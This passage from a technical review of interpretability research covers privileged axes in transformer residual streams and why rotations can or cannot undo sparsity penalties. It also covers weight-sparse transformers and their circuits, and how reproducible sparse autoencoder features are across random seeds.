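They gave two models the same 627 sentences and averaged each model's residual stream over the tokens of each sentence. For each channel in one model, they found the channel in the other with the strongest correlation, positive or negative, then measured that pair's correlation on held-out sentences. Correlation ignores a channel's overall size, so a large constant value does not raise it. They then randomly rotated one model's activations and repeated the procedure.

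The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but all 12 pairs of models showed it. The correlation after rotation is as high as 0.25 partly because the method picks the best match from hundreds of axes.

Rotation also lowered the channels' correlation with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, by 17% in one experiment and 27% in another, although the correlations were below 0.1 to begin with. Single channels were slightly better than random directions at tracking linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The average advantage ranged from 0.018 to 0.054, depending on the task.

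De Varda and colleagues then trained linear models to predict these properties from all the channels together. In every language model they tested, the prediction weights were concentrated in fewer channels with the native axes than with randomly rotated ones. A researcher would therefore need fewer native channels than random directions to find a property.

But the native axes were far from the best available. For each comparison, the researchers also searched for the highest-scoring rotation, and it beat the native axes in all 12 models. A single rotation also worked for all 16 linguistic tasks, with average correlations of 0.58 to 0.78 for the five groups of tasks. Finding this rotation required labelled examples, so minimizing a sparsity penalty wouldn't necessarily lead to it.

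#### When the preference appears

To find out whether the preference comes from the architecture or from training, de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, at 29 points during training and for five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the native axes had an average advantage of 0.003, which could easily be chance. By the end it was between 0.009 and 0.017, and most of the growth came after the first 30,000 of 143,000 steps.

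Training therefore creates most of the preference. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam might do this through the MLP's output weights. The nonlinearity fixes the neurons' axes, so if Adam causes a channel to receive most of its input from a few neurons, the channel may respond to the same things as those neurons. Nobody has yet tested whether the channels with the clearest preferences are the ones that depend on a few neurons.

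### Can the rotation between two models still look random?

Jordan McCann's *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (May 2026) found random-looking rotations between separately trained models, which seems to contradict these results. The main evidence comes from nine Pythia models, each with 70 million parameters and 512 channels.

McCann measured how far each fitted rotation was from the identity matrix by taking the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. The average distance was 31.99, close to the √(2 · 512), or 32.00, expected for a random rotation. The rotations' eigenvalues, which give their angles of rotation, also had the distribution expected for random rotations.

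Neither test can detect channels that match in a different order. If two models had identical channels in shuffled order, the matrix relating them would only reorder coordinates. Its distance from the identity would typically be about 31.97, and its eigenvalues would be spread almost evenly over all angles, so both tests would classify it as random. De Varda and colleagues' method would give a perfect score because it can pair any channel with any other.

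McCann's distance to the nearest reordering is more informative. It would be zero for shuffled copies, but McCann found 29.6, which rules out strong one-to-one matches between channels.

A weak preference is not. The distance D to the nearest reordering depends on the average entry a of the rotation matrix at the matched positions:

D² = 2 · 512 · (1 − a).

A distance of 29.6 gives a = 0.144. A typical entry of a random rotation has a magnitude of about 0.044, but the search for a reordering selects large entries. If every channel could be matched with the best of its 512 possible partners, chance alone would give an average of about 0.134, or 0.144 if matches may also have the opposite sign. McCann attributes the whole result to this selection effect. The observed value is at or slightly above these limits, so a small preference is possible, but checking this would require running the same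 search on simulated random rotations.

De Varda and colleagues found an advantage of about 0.014 between Pythia models of the same size, including the 70-million-parameter models. If we treat correlations as entries of the rotation matrix, which is only roughly right, an effect this large would change McCann's distance by about 0.24, or less than 1%, so the two results are compatible. The axes of separately trained models are almost unrelated, though some channels tend slightly to match.

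The average doesn't show how many channels are involved. An advantage of 0.014 could mean that all 512 channels match slightly better than chance, or that ten channels match perfectly while the rest stay at the chance level of 0.28. The difference matters a lot to someone who wants to interpret single channels.

Other evidence also suggests that any matches between the channels of separately trained models are weak or few. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* compares two 12-layer models trained from different seeds and finds that the directions they use for the same concepts are about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated directions would be. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) tried pairing the channels of separately trained BERT models before averaging the weights on their residual connections. Merging raised the loss by 7.3 to 7.6 with pairings shared across these connections,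 and by 4.95 with the channels in their original order. If most channels had a clear counterpart, pairing them should have helped. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligns two models by rotating the residual stream but only reordering the MLP neurons.

### What does this preference mean for a sparsity penalty?

Outlier channels are poor evidence that features lie on the axes. Kaul and colleagues found that the same channels had outlying values whatever the input, so they considered these channels an artefact of the optimizer and not a meaningful feature of the input. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, likewise notes that earlier work described the privileged basis only as a set of anomalous axes, without giving it a function. De Varda and colleagues provide better evidence that channels are meaningful, but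 they compared channels with random directions and didn't test whether any channel represents a single feature.

Outliers affect the L1 penalty because a large constant value adds less to it when concentrated on one axis than when spread over many. In the example with one channel fixed at 20, a random rotation raises the L1 norm from about 1,040 to about 1,170. A model trained with Adam may therefore start with a lower L1 norm than a randomly rotated copy, even if none of its features align with its axes.

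In the control that compares a penalized model with a rotated, unpenalized one, both models should use the same optimizer and the same kind of normalization. Otherwise, a difference in their outlier channels could be mistaken for an effect of the penalty.

#### Adam doesn't make rotation costly

Adam's bias toward particular axes doesn't prevent a network from lowering a sparsity penalty by rotation. Adam changes the steps that training takes but not the loss function, so the rotated copy with the lowest penalty still has the lowest total loss. Adam may speed up or slow down the rotation, and it could conceivably keep training from reaching the rotation with the lowest penalty. But staying near the original axes for this reason doesn't improve the network's performance on its task.

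The experiments with built-in rotations and OrthoAdam suggest that the preferred axes don't help the model, since removing them left performance essentially unchanged in both cases.

Mark Oskin's *Off-Axis, On Purpose* comes closest to testing a penalty directly. Oskin chose a random set of axes before training and added a loss term that pushed the average product of each pair of different coordinates along those axes towards zero. This is a decorrelation penalty, except that it doesn't subtract the means. Oskin applied it to several early layers of a 12-layer model trained with a version of Adam. The layers adopted the prescribed axes, and the model did as well on later language tests as it did without the penalty.

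A single rotation generally can't remove the correlations at several depths at once, so training probably changed more than the axes. Adam's bias toward particular axes didn't prevent the model from using arbitrary ones. Because Oskin chose the axes at random, the fact that they worked isn't evidence that they had any meaning beforehand.

Such a penalty may remove the slight advantage of native channels. L1 could move the axes closer to features, but it could also turn them towards a large constant direction or a mixture of features that often occur together. Anyone relying on native channels after penalized training would therefore have to measure their advantage again, against random rotations of the new model's residual stream.

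## Which sparsity constraints does a rotation not undo?

A transformer can rotate its residual stream freely because the neighbouring weights can compensate for the rotation. A sparsity constraint on those weights can limit these rotations, because rotating the weights can make zeros nonzero. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the weights (3, 0) into (2.12, 2.12), so a neuron that read only one channel depends on two. In a stream with 2,048 channels, a random rotation would make the neuron depend on all of them.

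If most weights have to be zero, a rotated copy of a network will usually violate this constraint even though it computes the same function. Reordering the channels or flipping their signs preserves the number of zeros, but almost any other rotation turns some zeros into nonzero weights. Limiting the number of nonzero weights therefore gives the residual stream a privileged basis without penalizing activations.

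### How many zeros can a rotation create?

A dense network cannot get around a weight-sparsity constraint by rotating its stream until most of its weights are zero, because a rotation has too few free parameters. A rotation of 1,000 channels has 1,000 · 999/2 = 499,500. A standard layer of that width has about 12 million weights, with one million in each of four attention matrices and four million in each of two MLP matrices. All the layers share one rotation, so a 12-layer model has about 144 million weights but still only 499,500 parameters to adjust to make most of them zero.

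If k particular weights in a network with N weights are fixed at zero, the possible networks form a family with N − k dimensions. Rotating them adds at most 499,500 dimensions. If k exceeds 499,500, the rotated family still has fewer than N dimensions and leaves out almost every network. A rotation of a generic dense model can therefore create at most 499,500 zeros, or 0.35% of the weights in 12 layers. It can create that many by making a single 1,000 × 1,000 matrix triangular. The free changes of basis inside attention heads can zero about another 1% of the weights if each head has 64 coordinates.

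Trained models aren't generic, and a rotation can gather their weakest directions into a few channels, as SliceGPT does. But deleting even a quarter of the channels this way made Llama-2 70B clearly worse at predicting text. Rotation alone can't come close to making 99.9% of a model's weights zero, so training a model that sparse has to produce a different computation.

### Training with mostly zero weights

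In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models at OpenAI. Most had 8 layers and 2,048 channels, and all were trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually over the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero in the sparsest models. The limit also covered the biases and token embeddings.

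They also limited activations, but more mildly. An activation function kept the largest quarter of the values and set the rest to zero at each read from the stream, at each write to it, and at several points inside the layers. They chose RMSNorm because LayerNorm's mean subtraction would turn zeros into nonzero values.

The cutoff at each read acts on individual channels, so it would give the stream a privileged basis even if the weights were dense. The design therefore doesn't isolate the effect of weight sparsity, although Gao and colleagues did vary the limits on weights and activations separately. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and simple circuits. With sparser weights, they could allow more active values before features became polysemantic.

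The kurtosis of the residual stream also rose as the weights became sparser. Features moving onto channels would raise it, but a few outlier channels could too, so the circuits are better evidence that features moved onto channels.

For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that kept the task loss at 0.15, with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average value. They measured a circuit's size by the number of its edges, the nonzero weights connecting its neurons, channels and attention coordinates. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Freezing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task.

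Some of that factor of 16 may come from the choice of axes, because the search also builds the dense model's circuits out of single channels, and those channels point in nearly arbitrary directions. Rotating the dense model's stream before the search might shrink its circuits without changing what it computes. Gao and colleagues don't report this baseline. The parameter count rules out producing the sparse weights by rotation, but we can't tell from it how much smaller the dense circuits could become.

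#### How one model closes a quotation

In one task, the model has to end a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer writes to two channels at the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value. Its query is constant, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening quote and copies the type. The copied value raises the probability of the matching closing quote.

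These are residual stream channels, and the design of an ordinary transformer doesn't give individual channels a meaning. After a random rotation, each of the two quantities would be spread over the whole stream, and reading them would take thousands of weights.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention coordinates have only 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of these. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. One node in this circuit kept its meaning across all the training text. Its activation was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They picked that node because it was unusually clean, and some other nodes in the circuit were less so.

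### Are the small circuits real?

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on short stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

Drori then searched for a circuit that there was no reason to expect in the model, one that outputs "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the correct pronoun. Choosing which nodes to delete is a form of training, and it can produce behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

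The search can also find circuits that don't work the way the full model does. One model usually predicted the right pronoun in sentences about two people, including 81% of the time when both had the same gender. Drori ran the search 100 times using only sentences about a man and a woman, and many of the resulting circuits almost always failed when the genders matched.

Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits, so the criticism may apply less strongly to the original results. Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training.

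At least one of the explanations in the original paper passes a stronger test. The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If that is how the model counts, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction in the full model, with nothing deleted. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

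#### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual weights without searching for circuits. They removed a single MLP weight and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to predict those places. They counted the weight as interpretable if, on new text, restoring it only at the places the program predicted recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. They excluded programs that selected more than half of the text.

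| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model, Python code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model, short stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, short stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense, general text | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. An MLP weight connects a neuron to a channel, so it should be easiest to interpret when both the neuron and the channel have a clear meaning. The neurons have privileged axes in both models, but only the sparse model has a constraint that gives its channels meaning. The rotation argument therefore predicts the gap between the models. But the gap could also arise because a dense model spreads its computation across many more weights, so removing any one of them has little effect.

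Most of the nonzero weights still failed the test in both sparse models. The test covers only when a weight matters, so even the weights that passed may do something more complicated than described.

### What does weight sparsity cost?

Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered through a matrix save them little work. The researchers don't expect better hardware to remove this disadvantage, and think such models will probably never match the most capable ones.

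Their circuits for harder tasks still included polysemantic nodes, and some concepts were spread across several nodes. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, wider models were more capable and easier to interpret, so more width might help. But they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes this as a challenge.

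Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, found a constraint that takes less compute. They fine-tuned existing models to use as few connections between tokens as possible while keeping the loss close to a target. OLMo-7B kept only 0.44% of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across the models and tasks they studied, circuits needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges.

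Rotation can't undo a sparsity constraint on attention patterns. Freely rotating the residual stream leaves every attention pattern unchanged, so it neither adds nor removes connections between tokens. For the same reason, the constraint doesn't favour any axes in the stream. Sparse attention makes it easier to see which tokens exchange information, but not how a vector represents that information.

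### How does a sparse autoencoder get around rotation?

An SAE leaves the model alone and applies the penalty to a new set of coordinates. For an activation vector x, the version that Bricken and colleagues used computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c), x̂ = b + W_d f,

where f lists the feature activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The ReLU acts on each entry of f separately, so the axes of f are privileged whether or not the axes of x are. Because f usually has more entries than x, it can also have separate entries for features that share dimensions in superposition, which no rotation of x could provide.

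An SAE could still reduce the penalty by shrinking its feature activations and lengthening the columns of W_d to compensate. The standard remedy is to fix each column's length at 1, which removes this scaling symmetry (Paulo and Belrose, 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*).

Now rotate the model's activations, so that x becomes Rx. Replace Wₑ with WₑRᵀ, b with Rb and W_d with RW_d. The input to the ReLU becomes

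WₑRᵀ(Rx − Rb) + c = Wₑ(x − b) + c,

so every feature has the same activation as before. The reconstruction becomes Rx̂, and the error keeps its length. The L1 penalty and the column lengths don't change either. Every SAE for the original activations therefore has an equally good counterpart for the rotated ones, with the same features active on the same inputs. Only the lists of numbers that describe the feature directions are different.

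Rotating the model's residual stream can't lower an SAE's penalty, and a researcher doesn't need to find good axes before training one. The objective is equivalent before and after the rotation, but a training run on rotated activations could still learn different features, because SAEs usually train with Adam, whose updates depend on the axes.

#### L1 can still reward the wrong features

Suppose the features a and b lie at right angles, have strength 1 when active and sometimes occur together. An SAE with one feature for each pays an L1 penalty of 2 when both are present. If it has a third feature to spare, it can use the activations

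ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a) and √2 · ReLU(a + b − 1),

with the third feature pointing along the diagonal between a and b. If only a is present, the three activations are 1, 0 and 0. If both are present, they are 0, 0 and 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect in every case, but the penalty for the pair falls from 2 to 1.41.

Adding a feature for the combination of a and b therefore lowers the L1 penalty, even if a and b rarely coincide. The feature for a then does not activate on some inputs that contain a. This resembles feature absorption, in which other features partly take over a concept that should have its own feature. The SAE blocks rotation, but it can still lower the penalty in other ways that don't separate the features correctly.

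### Do different seeds find the same features?

If the activations had only one good sparse description, SAEs with different random starting weights should find the same features in a different order. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and matching their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features.

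On the smaller Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 features, the share was 42%. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were interpretable, so a single SAE probably lacks features that another would learn.

#### A smaller version of the rotation problem

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, differing only in their seeds, on a middle layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

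| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK, keeping the 64 largest | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The L1 version was much more stable but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 more stable than TopK. Low overall agreement between seeds is therefore partly due to the kind of SAE, not only to the activations.

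Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features together spanned a similar subspace from one seed to the next, even though the individual features changed. To see how this could happen, they made artificial data with 80 features in general positions and 20 more in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane about equally well.

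An SAE can therefore fix the axes in most of the space but leave them undetermined in a small part of it, where its features are identifiable only up to rotations or mixtures. This fits the GPT-2 results but may not explain all of them. The unstable features there had an effective dimension about 60% that of the full space, far more than a plane's two dimensions. Removing them did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features.

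#### Do more data or fewer features help?

In the same GPT-2 setting, more training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. But reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, so accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has settled on particular features.

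Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features, provided that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions have the same features, apart from their order. If several different sets of features are equally good, two SAEs can learn different features no matter how much data they are trained on.

Smaller SAEs agree more across seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of features matched across seeds for SAEs with 512 features, 87.0% for those with 4,096, and 54.5% for those with 32,768. The largest SAEs also had twice as many active features, which may explain some of the drop.

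Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, raised agreement between seeds by penalizing the SAE's squared weights. On Pythia-70M, the share of live features that appeared with all three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty killed most of the features, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 in one setting. At those rates, the number of shared features would have risen from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller relative increase than in the percentage. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from having fewer features, but they didn't compare their SAEs with unpenalized ones of the same reduced size.

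### Constraining the model or describing it

Rotation alone cannot satisfy the constraint imposed by either weight sparsity or SAEs, but only weight sparsity changes how the model computes. If a weight is zero, no information passes through it, so a researcher can rule out that connection. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* says the method's main advantage is that the interactions between neurons and channels are certain to be sparse. The drawback is that it requires a new, much less efficient model.

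Training an SAE does not affect the model's performance, and researchers have trained them on systems as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. But a description can be sparse and accurate without matching the parts that the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues could check this on their sparse model because they knew which eight neuron vectors made up each MLP output. To favor the SAE, they gave it as many features as the layer had neurons and the same limit of eight active at a time.

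The SAE's reconstruction error was only 3.8% of the variance, but the average cosine similarity between a true neuron vector and the closest SAE direction was 0.465. We estimate that random directions would score about 0.24, so the SAE did better than chance but was far from recovering the neurons. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input instead of from the output itself, scored 0.709. It has to reproduce what the layer does, which seems to narrow down the possible features.

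Interpretable features aren't proof of a match either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Many of the features still scored high on automatic interpretability tests, but few reappeared with another seed. Reproducibility is therefore a useful additional check, though the model could still never use a feature that is reproducible.

Gao and colleagues also tried to combine the two approaches by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two residual streams at every layer. Each bridge works like an SAE whose features are the sparse model's channels, but training also requires that a computation can switch from one model to the other partway through. The features therefore have to support the sparse model's later steps as well as reconstruct the dense model's activations.

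In a pair of four-layer models, they switched the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to a channel that predicts colons in Python had a weaker effect. The researchers chose both channels by hand and call the results preliminary.
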